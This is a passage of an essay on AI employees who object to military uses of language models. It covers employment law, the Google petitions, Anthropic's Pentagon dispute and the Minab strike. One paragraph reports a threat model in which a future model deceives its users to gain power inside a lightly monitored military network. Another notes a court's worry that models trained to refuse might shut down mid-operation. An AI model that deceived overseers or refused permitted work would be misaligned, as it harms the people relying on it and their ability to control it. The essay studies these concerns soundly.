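Without such an agreement, an employee who refuses has to rely on general employment law. The closest precedent is a 1989 case in Germany's Federal Labour Court about doctors at a pharmaceutical company who had refused to work on an anti-nausea drug. The drug had obvious civilian uses, but a company document had mentioned that it might also sell well in a nuclear war because it could suppress vomiting caused by radiation. The doctors feared that the drug would help make such a war seem manageable.

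The court held that German employers must take an employee's conscience into account when they assign work. Judges ask whether the conflict is serious for that person, and they don't decide whether her moral view is correct. They then weigh whether she should have expected such work when she signed her contract, whether the employer needs her in particular to do it, and whether similar conflicts are likely in the future. If the employer has no other suitable work for her, it may still be able to dismiss her.

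These tests are easier to meet for an engineer who objects to one military project after joining a company that had promised not to build weapons. Someone who objects to the base model would have more trouble meeting them, because the conflict would come up every working day and the company might have little other work for her.

British law gives employees no general right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination because of religion or philosophical belief, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) the Employment Appeal Tribunal set out what counts as a philosophical belief. It must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty part of human life, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. Pacifism would very probably qualify, but a view that Google's latest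 Pentagon contract is too loosely worded probably would not. Even a pacifist might lose if her employer applied the same rule to everyone and could show that requiring staff to work on its main product was a proportionate way to run the business.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless this causes "undue hardship". The Supreme Court made that defence harder to use in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), ruling that the burden on the business must be substantial. Federal regulations extend the protection to moral beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious ones. Title VII does not protect purely political objections.

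An older American case, *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), closely resembles the base-model problem. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel for various industrial uses until his employer transferred him to a department that built tank turrets. Every other department also made weapons, so he quit, and the Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits. Thomas had said he could in good conscience help produce steel that might end up in a tank. An engineer who draws the same line can train a base model and refuse only the military fine-tuning. If she also objects to the base model, a transfer would have to take her off the company's main product, and her employer would have a much better chance of showing that accommodating her is a substantial burden.

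## Refusing together and changing what the company sells

An engineer who cannot avoid contributing to the base model can still try to change who her company sells it to. If the company stops selling the model to armed forces, or limits what they may do with it, the policy covers every contributor's work, and nobody has to change teams or prove a conscientious objection. But only the company's leaders can set such a policy, so staff need some way to press them, and the leaders can later reverse it.

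### The Maven petition and Google's pledge

In April 2018 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the Project Maven contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026). That was nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company. In June Google told staff that it would let the contract run out, and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue.

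The Next Web attributes the success mainly to money. Maven brought in a few million dollars, which a company that relied on advertising revenue could easily give up. In October 2018 Google also dropped its bid for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the work might not fit its principles and that Google lacked some of the required government certifications. It may have lacked them partly because the nine engineers had refused to build the air gap.

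Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the US Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven software. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and split its successor among four companies the next year, including Google. The protest kept Google's engineers off Maven, but there is no public evidence of whether it delayed the programme, or for how long.

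The pledge was also narrower than many people remember. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) quotes the main clause, which ruled out AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. That wording suits a product built for one task. Injury is never the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so Google could probably have sold Gemini for intelligence analysis without breaking the pledge. The word "implementation" might have covered a targeting system that used Gemini, but Google would have decided whether it did.

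DeepMind got a broader promise when Google bought it in 2014. According to Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, the agreement said that none of DeepMind's technology would go to military or intelligence uses. TIME reported in 2024 that an ethics board meant to oversee such matters had met only once, and that Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces, including Israel's. A promise between a parent company and its subsidiary is weak because no outsider can enforce it.

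In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter about these sales. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate military use of Google Cloud, end military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such access in future. Four people told TIME that, three months later, Google had done none of this.

### Work done under a ban

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", and Turner reasonably replies that this contradicts the removal.

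About three months later, Google Cloud was offering Gemini for classified networks. Large models take many months to develop, so the people who built it must have done much of the work while the pledge was still in force. Some of them may have joined Google because of the pledge.

OpenAI's staff had the same experience a year earlier. The company banned all military use when Shoker joined in 2021. In 2024 it replaced the ban with wording that she calls "light on specifics", and by the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defence against drones. A researcher who cleaned training data under the ban in 2022 may well have contributed to models that the company later offered to the Pentagon.

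A ban therefore separates contributors from military applications only while it lasts. If the company changes its policy, it can sell the models it already has for military use, whatever promises it made to the people who trained them. Shoker thinks leaders keep these policies vague to preserve their options.

A better pledge would include terms for changing it. For example, the company could promise to give a year's notice and to keep any model trained before the announcement away from military customers. The company would give up little, because companies replace their models so often, and staff would have time to move or leave before their work went to a new customer. Neither Google's pledge nor OpenAI's ban gave staff that time.

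### The petitions of 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered every Pentagon AI contract to include an any-lawful-use clause. Staff at Google tried to stop their company from accepting the clause for classified work. The table combines figures from The Next Web, from Nolan, and from Turner's own account of the campaign.

| Attempt | Signers | Demand | Leverage | Result |
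|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to Jeff Dean, February | About 250 staff of DeepMind and Google Research | Use his influence to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | An executive whom Google could hardly replace | Dean backed Anthropic in court, but Google signed |
| Court brief, March | Employees of Google and OpenAI, 18 of them from DeepMind | Protect Anthropic from punishment | Expertise, and Dean's name | Some Pentagon officials grew warier of Google |
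| DeepMind letter, by April | More than 100 DeepMind staff | No use of DeepMind's work for weapons or autonomous targeting | Scarce skills | Google signed |
| Letter to Pichai, April | About 600 at first, including 20 directors and vice presidents, and later about 1,000 | Refuse classified AI work | Publicity and senior names | Google signed within days |

Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner, who organised the petition, also persuaded him to sign the brief, in which employees of Anthropic's competitors argued that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. The employees filed it in both of Anthropic's lawsuits, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* dates the appeals court filing to 13 March.

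Five days later the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered Maven, and the brief had added to their fear that the company might pull out again. This is the best evidence that the 2026 campaign had any effect on the Pentagon. It also suggests that the Maven protest was still affecting the Pentagon eight years later. But Google signed in late April, so the brief delayed the deal by six weeks at most, and possibly not at all.

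Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026. The later letter had proportionally far less support, with 1,000 signatures from a workforce of roughly 190,000, or about 0.5%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind letter of 2024 also failed, although 5% of the staff backed it. Google also had much more to lose by giving way in 2026. The Next Web values the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars, and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

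Organising had become harder too. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff had not heard of the letter to Pichai. Google had also fired 28 employees in 2024 for protesting against its cloud contract with Israel, according to The Next Web, so employees who protested publicly had reason to worry about their jobs.

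Google left the drone-swarm contest after its ethics review, but no public evidence links that decision to a petition. Reviewers can object to a drone swarm before the company commits to it. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, however, they may never hear of a use they would have rejected. The contest went ahead without Google, and SpaceX and xAI were among the participants.

### Turner's contract framework

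Turner thought a company could easily ignore a petition that proposed no alternative, so he wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. His terms would have forbidden autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

The chief scientist would have chosen a review body to advise on each contract. Google Cloud, which wanted the sales, would have held two of the body's seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would have listed every time he did. Abolishing the body would have required advance notice and disclosure of any unresolved breaches, which was a sensible response to what had happened to the 2018 principles.

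Turner raised the idea with Dean over lunch in March, but Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the document to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues looked at it and seemed interested, but Turner says the senior staff never answered him. Google signed a few weeks later.

His plan relied on very few people. Turner judged that Google would shrug off the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers but not the loss of Dean, and he distrusted larger coalitions because the company could buy off some of the members. A simple calculation supports him. If ten people threaten to leave together, and each has a 90% chance of holding firm, then

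chance that all ten hold firm = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If the threat needs only eight of them to hold firm, the chance that enough do rises to 93%. This assumes they decide independently, but people in such a group tend to watch one another and may give up together. Organisers should still avoid a plan that fails as soon as one person accepts a bonus.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, since the deal contained no binding concessions. That inference is weak, because Google might have received such a threat and signed anyway. Dean left Google in August 2026 without publicly giving the Pentagon deal as his reason. His departure exposes a flaw in the framework, which depended on a trustworthy chief scientist to choose the reviewers, because Google's management would now be choosing his successor.

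Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. Google could then have walked away, and he hoped an early show of independence might have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to hold out too.

### A research strike on Gemini

Researchers could also put pressure on Google through a research strike, in which they would stop all work that improves Gemini, such as testing new training methods or fixing the model's faults. They might continue with other science, such as predicting protein shapes.

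The strike has to target the base model because if workers boycotted only the Pentagon's projects, Google could keep improving Gemini for everyone, including the Pentagon. Gemini also matters far more to Google's business than any one defence contract, so delaying it would give the strikers more leverage.

Striking together can have a larger effect than the same people refusing separately, because it removes their replacements. Suppose that 50 researchers each bring the next release forward by one day, and that each has an 80% chance of being easy to replace with a colleague. Then

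separate refusals: 50 × 0.2 = 10 days' delay
joint strike: 50 × 1 = 50 days' delay

The second figure is a maximum, since Google could move people from other teams, and the total gain from several improvements to a model isn't simply the sum of their separate gains. The delay would also affect hospitals and schools. The military would keep the model it already has and could use ChatGPT or Grok for newer features, so the strikers would do little direct damage to the Pentagon, but they could win a change in the contract.

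British strikers might also lack legal protection from dismissal, which applies only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse assignments might qualify, but one against a contract with a foreign army might not. If the strike ended without a new limit on sales, everyone who returned to work on Gemini would start contributing to military applications again.

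### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when the company itself refuses, though it is a limited test because Anthropic never refused military work as such. Its policy for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing any lawful use in autumn 2025, the company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, keeping only the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

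Even Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was provisional, since it rested on the unreliability of today's models. Chief executive Dario Amodei offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Shoker points out that he was open to weapons without human supervision in the future, a position she considers less restrictive than existing American policy. In June 2026 Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. He said such a use would not have broken either of the company's limits.

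Anthropic's position could somewhat reassure an engineer who objected only to autonomous weapons, but not a pacifist or anyone who objected to helping human commanders choose targets.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits or declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is dangerous.

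Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. But talks with Anthropic continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote in an email to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

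The government's case was about control over military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in them, citing its leaders' statement that the Pentagon could call them for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had confirmed before the blacklisting that he did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably dislike a contract that might require a phone call during a crisis.

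### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the District Court struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

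A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters reported that the majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down mid-operation. That is a fair worry about refusals trained into a model, but a less convincing reason to punish Anthropic for its two limits, because these were purely contractual and the company could not shut down a deployed model.

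Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel decisions in three major cases since 2018.

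At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic was therefore still excluded from Pentagon contracts, but the wider bans were no longer in force. The Pentagon said in the autumn that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. If Anthropic wins its lawsuit and the Pentagon takes it back as a supplier, Anthropic's engineers will be contributing to military work again. Those who want no part in such work may have mixed feelings about the lawsuit.

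### When a rival takes the contract

The Pentagon had found substitutes for Claude by October, a little over seven months after Anthropic refused. Judging by how Maven's users received ChatGPT and Grok, the military may have lost little by switching. It kept using Claude for much of those seven months, including during the war with Iran. Amodei had offered to help with a smooth transition. This was responsible towards soldiers who relied on the model, but it reduced whatever pressure the refusal put on the Pentagon.

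A refusal does more when the remaining suppliers are worse. If the best willing company is three months behind, the armed forces get each new ability about three months later than they would have done. If it is equally good, they lose only the time it takes to switch. To deny them the technology altogether, every supplier would have to refuse. With four companies that each had a 50% chance of refusing independently, the chance of that would be

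0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Turner himself thinks that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever the others did, and an army can always download open weights.

The precedent could also discourage other suppliers from refusing. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company says being designated a supply chain risk has cost it billions in lost business. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what the government may treat as such a risk. The association represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is plausible. A board that might have turned down an any-lawful-use clause in 2025 now has to consider that the government could blacklist the company.

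But Anthropic's refusal probably influenced what its competitors asked for. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so its quick agreement with the Pentagon angered some of its staff and led customers to boycott ChatGPT. Nolan reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's contract mentions the same two subjects, but only in its unenforceable "should not" passage. Better contract terms are therefore the most promising result of the 2026 refusals. OpenAI's terms are the best example, as far as anyone can tell from the parts it has published.

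### Evidence that a refusal worked

Signatures and press coverage, which organisers often count, don't show that the military use of a model has changed. Better terms would state what the customer "shall not" do and let someone with a security clearance check compliance. If the company keeps the contract secret, staff can at least ask whether the company's lawyers consider the limits binding.

Delay is harder to prove. That would require the date the Pentagon planned to introduce a model, the date it did, and evidence that the refusal caused the difference. An official's statement that the department had waited because of a staff protest would be good evidence. The reported hesitation over Google comes close, but nobody has published the original timetable. The clearest sign that a refusal had set a precedent would be another large supplier turning down the any-lawful-use clause after seeing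 Anthropic do so, and none of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list did.

An engineer who mainly wants to stop contributing needs to know only that her company has stopped supplying the model, that contractors and other agencies aren't passing it on, and that the company can't quietly resume sales. She doesn't need to show that the Pentagon is worse off. Anthropic's case shows why she needs to check other agencies. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports cited by the District Court said that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun using the company's new Mythos model.

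## Staying to make military uses safer

An engineer who could stop working on the base model may stay because soldiers use it. The Pentagon will have a language model whatever she does, so she would rather it have one that careful people trained and tested. She admits that she contributes to military uses, but thinks her contribution does more good than harm.

Her reply combines three claims: that safety work reduces mistakes, that it preserves people's ability to understand and stop a system, and that it gives safety staff a say in what their company agrees to. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an evaluator might catch hundreds of errors a year without influencing any contracts.

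### Fewer mistakes

An analyst might ask a model to summarise intercepted messages and get a summary that confuses two men with the same name. A developer who stays and trains the model not to make this mistake makes the man who could be wrongly identified safer, which resigning without fixing the fault would not do.

Armed forces may also need the help. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, report that militaries around the world worry about lacking the expertise to update their rules as AI changes. They argue for new rules on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. One danger they describe is "brittleness", a sharp drop in performance when a system meets conditions unlike its training data. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.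 Even a system trained on many landscapes can fail if its developers tested and tuned it only in Europe, because the tuning may make it worse in other conditions. Such failures are hard to notice in peacetime, and people who study them are more likely than commanders to find them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the same concern in his public statement of February 2026. He wrote that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that using them this way would endanger both American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

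Amodei also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". If the joint research had succeeded, he would have had much less reason to withhold Claude from them. An engineer who opposes these weapons only because they make mistakes could join such a project with a clear conscience, but one who thinks a machine should never decide whom to kill would be helping to bring them into use.

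### When a better model causes more errors

Reliability can also increase use. The number of errors depends on both:

errors = uses × error rate

Suppose an armed force uses a model 1,000 times a month for a task, and the model is wrong 4% of the time. Safety staff then halve the error rate.

| | Uses | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| After it, with the same use | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
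| After it, with three times the use | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

Total errors fall only if use grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate halves, so total errors fall as long as use stays below 2,000.

The effect of the safety work depends on why use grew. If commanders tripled their use because the model was better, the safety work added 20 errors. If they would have tripled it anyway, the old model would have made 3,000 × 4% = 120 errors, so the safety work prevented 60.

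The Pentagon seems to require some reliability before it adopts a model. It compared a new Claude model's answers with baselines before approving it, and OpenAI stayed out of classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready. But a model that has passed such tests may spread for other reasons, such as convenience or an order from senior officials. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that the deputy defence secretary required every service to adopt Maven by September 2026, and that officials justified this by citing Maven's overall performance in the war with Iran. That would link performance to adoption quite directly, but the article is weak evidence because it is unsigned and names none of the officials. It is unclear how much a lower error rate increases a model's use.

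The extra uses may also replace less accurate human work. If people had been doing the other 2,000 tasks with a 5% error rate, they made 100 errors, which with the model's 40 gave an old total of 140. The new total of 60 is a large improvement, even though the model makes more errors than before. This defence fails if the extra uses are strikes that nobody would otherwise have had time to plan.

Maven's arrival in Somalia in December 2017 is a rough real-world parallel. The monitoring group Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. Its figures, given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), show that strikes attributed to American forces rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

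At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Even if Maven had halved the share of strikes that harmed civilians, to one in fourteen, the number of harmful strikes would have risen from about 9 to 11.

These figures can't show that Maven caused any of the deaths. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, as Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn*. In 2017 Maven was also an image-recognition system, not a language model. But the figures do count against the claim that better targeting software reliably reduces civilian deaths.

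### Accurate work for a wrong purpose

A system can do its own task correctly and still contribute to a wrongful death. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so better detection would not have prevented the attack.

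A more accurate model does more harm when it is used for a wrong purpose. If a government uses a model to pick out peaceful dissidents for arrest, each correct answer harms someone. Over 1,000 uses, cutting the error rate from 4% to 2% raises the number of dissidents correctly identified from 960 to 980. The improvement also spares 20 people whom the police would have mistaken for dissidents, but no safety researcher would want credit for identifying the 20 additional dissidents.

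Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that debates about dangerous AI have focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI. They point to Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza as a precedent for error-prone predictions accompanied by many civilian deaths. Neither is a general-purpose model, as they acknowledge, but companies have since proposed using such models for similar work. The contractor Primer, for example, advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, although such sources are often wrong.

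The criticism applies to safety teams as well as governments. A team can spend years making sure a model won't explain how to make nerve gas and never test whether it confuses two men with the same name.

Khlaaf and colleagues also worry about personal data, because developers train commercial models on large amounts of it and it can help an army or a police force find someone. They recommend removing it from training data and suggest that governments may have to keep military systems separate from commercial models altogether. Separation would free people who build the base model from contributing to military versions, which safety work on a shared model cannot do.

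### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing about 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

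Some of the causes are fairly well established. American investigators concluded within two weeks that the United States was responsible (The New York Times, 2026). Their preliminary finding was that officers had built the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Futurism. AI also clearly had a large part in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

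The part AI played in this strike is much less clear. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence and satellite images, and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises that report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which presents one of several causes as the main one. The former officials and other sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people instead. Both accounts could be true, since software may recommend a target based on a bad record that people should have corrected.

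Maven's involvement would not by itself show that a language model was involved, because Maven also combines sensor data and recognises objects in images. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude was used extensively in the war but did not draw up lists of targets. Amodei has said the company doesn't know what part, if any, Claude had. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so an alignment researcher at Anthropic had no way to find out whether her work had contributed to the deaths.

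An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years earlier, but the note was missed because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. A model that could search all those systems might have found the note, which is probably the best argument from Minab for making military AI better.

Reading the target record more accurately would not have helped, because the record was out of date. Another warning might not have helped either. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform already had built-in alerts and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also drastically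 cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. No one at an AI company can make up for that by training a better model.

### People who can understand and stop a system

Safety work might also prevent such disasters by helping people notice when a system is wrong and overrule it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a case in which faulty sensors cause a weapon to select a target and the operator can't override it in time. If the system displayed its evidence and stopped reliably on command, the operator would have a better chance of intervening in time. Research on explaining models' decisions could therefore save lives even if it never made a model more accurate.

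The case for staying is stronger still for people who fear that a future model might deceive its users to gain power. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, argues that a military network would be an especially bad place for this to happen, because the model would have access to powerful decision-makers and infrastructure, and few trained people would be checking its reasoning. The victims could include civilians in every country. Even a pacifist might think that preventing this justifies some work on a model that soldiers use, though the company's own staff can rarely monitor a model on an isolated network.

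In practice, people who trust a system tend to check it less, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "overtrust". They give the example of commanders who defer to faulty advice from a planning system. The effect can cancel out an improvement:

errors that get through = model's error rate × share of errors that people miss

If a model is wrong 4% of the time and its users miss a quarter of the errors, 1% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If the developer halves the error rate, but the users become less careful and miss 60% of the errors, that figure rises to 1.2%. The combined system is then slightly worse, even though the model is better.

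Time also limits human review. If Maven did suggest 1,000 targets in a day, one team working around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Twenty teams would have had about 29 minutes per target, which may be enough to read a file but probably not to order new satellite images. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision at Minab, and he may well be right. If so, the strike happened even though a person could have prevented it.

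A safety researcher can make it possible to stop a system, but commanders decide how many people will have time to do so. Work on oversight is therefore most useful when the military customer also limits the pace of operations. An engineer at Google or OpenAI has little say over that pace unless the company writes such limits into its contracts.

### A seat at the table

People who stay often hope to influence those contracts. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, is the most prominent example. According to Turner, he once tried to place DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused, he came to believe in mutual trust and having a say in decisions instead. Hassabis doubted that such a board would make the right choice under real pressure.

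One good reason to stay is that someone inside the company can object to a contract before anyone signs it, whereas outsiders usually learn of it from the news. An employee may also know how a model fails, which gives her an argument that executives can't easily dismiss. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review suggests that internal objections sometimes succeed, and Turner himself takes it as a sign that the review has some influence.

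Hassabis gave a general standard for such decisions in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025): "the benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm". Turner replies that Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses it will never hear about.

Turner's main objection is that Hassabis was involved in Google's classified agreement but secured no binding terms in it. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst Turner had thought possible. He also disputes that an executive is more dependable than a board. He argues that an executive faces the same pressure at the decisive moment, and that his shares, friendships and self-image give him reasons to go along.

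One contract can't prove that insiders never matter, but safety-minded staff had pressed hardest on this one. It is also unclear whether Hassabis wanted stricter terms. Claw Times, citing Business Insider, reports that he told staff in January 2026 that DeepMind was "leaning more" into defence and security work and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach. An engineer who stays because she trusts an executive should find out whether he shares her objection.

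She should also consider how long he will keep the seat. In August Hassabis handed daily management of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now oversees Gemini's development and reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis say in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis will still advise on models and research as DeepMind's chair and the parent company's chief scientist. He may keep much of his influence, but staff who had relied on his authority over Gemini have lost part of their reason for staying.

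Turner adds that staying can use up influence. If people announce a limit and keep working after the company crosses it, managers learn that they can ignore the next one. This is a serious problem for executives who signed a pledge against autonomous weapons. It matters less to a junior evaluator who never announced a limit, but she probably had little influence to lose.

Most engineers have no such seat. They can test their influence by trying to name a decision from the past year that would have gone differently without them, such as a delayed release or a contract restriction, rather than a meeting they were invited to. Even influence over a company may not extend to its customer. After Anthropic held to its two limits, the Pentagon moved 90% of its classified AI work away from the company's models by September, the Pentagon's technology chief told reporters (Constantin (2026), in *Top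 Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### Safety projects that help whoever uses the model

For an engineer who stays for the sake of safety, the best projects reduce harm even if the customer's aims are bad, work even if the company can't see how the customer uses the model, and do little to make the model better at finding or attacking people.

| Project | What it could prevent | How it could fail |
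|---|---|---|
| Training a model to point out old or missing information | Confident claims about a site based on outdated records | Users ignore the warning |
| Testing under unfamiliar conditions | Use in places where the model fails | The developer fixes the faults and use expands |
| Keeping records of what the model saw and recommended | Disputes about its role, and repeated mistakes | The customer keeps the records secret |
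| Making a system easy to stop | Errors that continue after someone notices them | Nobody has time to intervene |
| Removing personal data from training | Identifying and tracking private people | The customer adds its own data |

Removing personal data is unusual because it makes the model worse at a harmful task. Unlike improved accuracy, it protects a dissident from his own government as well as from a foreign army. The company would probably dislike this, since the same data may make the product more useful to ordinary customers.

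Good records could have settled whether Claude was involved at Minab, though they would not have saved anyone there. They add little to what a model can do for an analyst, so they are unlikely to increase its use much. They need to be kept on the customer's network, where the company can't access them, and an independent investigator must have the right to read them.

Tests are most useful when they check a narrow claim that could be false, an approach that Khlaaf and colleagues borrow from safety engineering. For example, a tester could check whether a model names the right person in 98% of messages in a particular dialect, whereas "the model is reliable" is too vague to test. If the model fails, the tester has a specific reason to advise against using it for that dialect, though the company may prefer to train it further and sell it for that purpose.

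General work on accuracy is harder to defend as safety work. It prevents errors if the customer has good aims and doesn't start using the model more, but an engineer who improves the base model can't ensure either. Fine-tuning a model to select targets more accurately is harder still to defend, because it involves her more closely in the strikes. She would need good reasons to think that the strikes are justified and would happen anyway.

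Much of the more promising work can also be done outside the companies that supply armed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to help write and apply the rules for military systems, which a university or a regulator could pay them to do. They also warn that military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clearly telling them or letting them opt out. A supplier's employees do have better access to its newest models, so the case for staying is strongest for someone whose project needs that access.

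## Leaving the company

An engineer who cannot get a transfer and doubts that safety work justifies staying can still resign, which is the one step that needs nobody's permission. Resigning does not entirely end her contribution to military uses, and other steps might, so the people who call it the only real option are not quite right.

### The resignations of 2026

Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who had campaigned inside Google against its classified deal, found he could no longer work after the company signed it in April. He thinks he would otherwise have stayed a few months longer. He did not approach rival laboratories, and he turned down OpenAI's safety team when it contacted him. He was unemployed when he published his account that summer.

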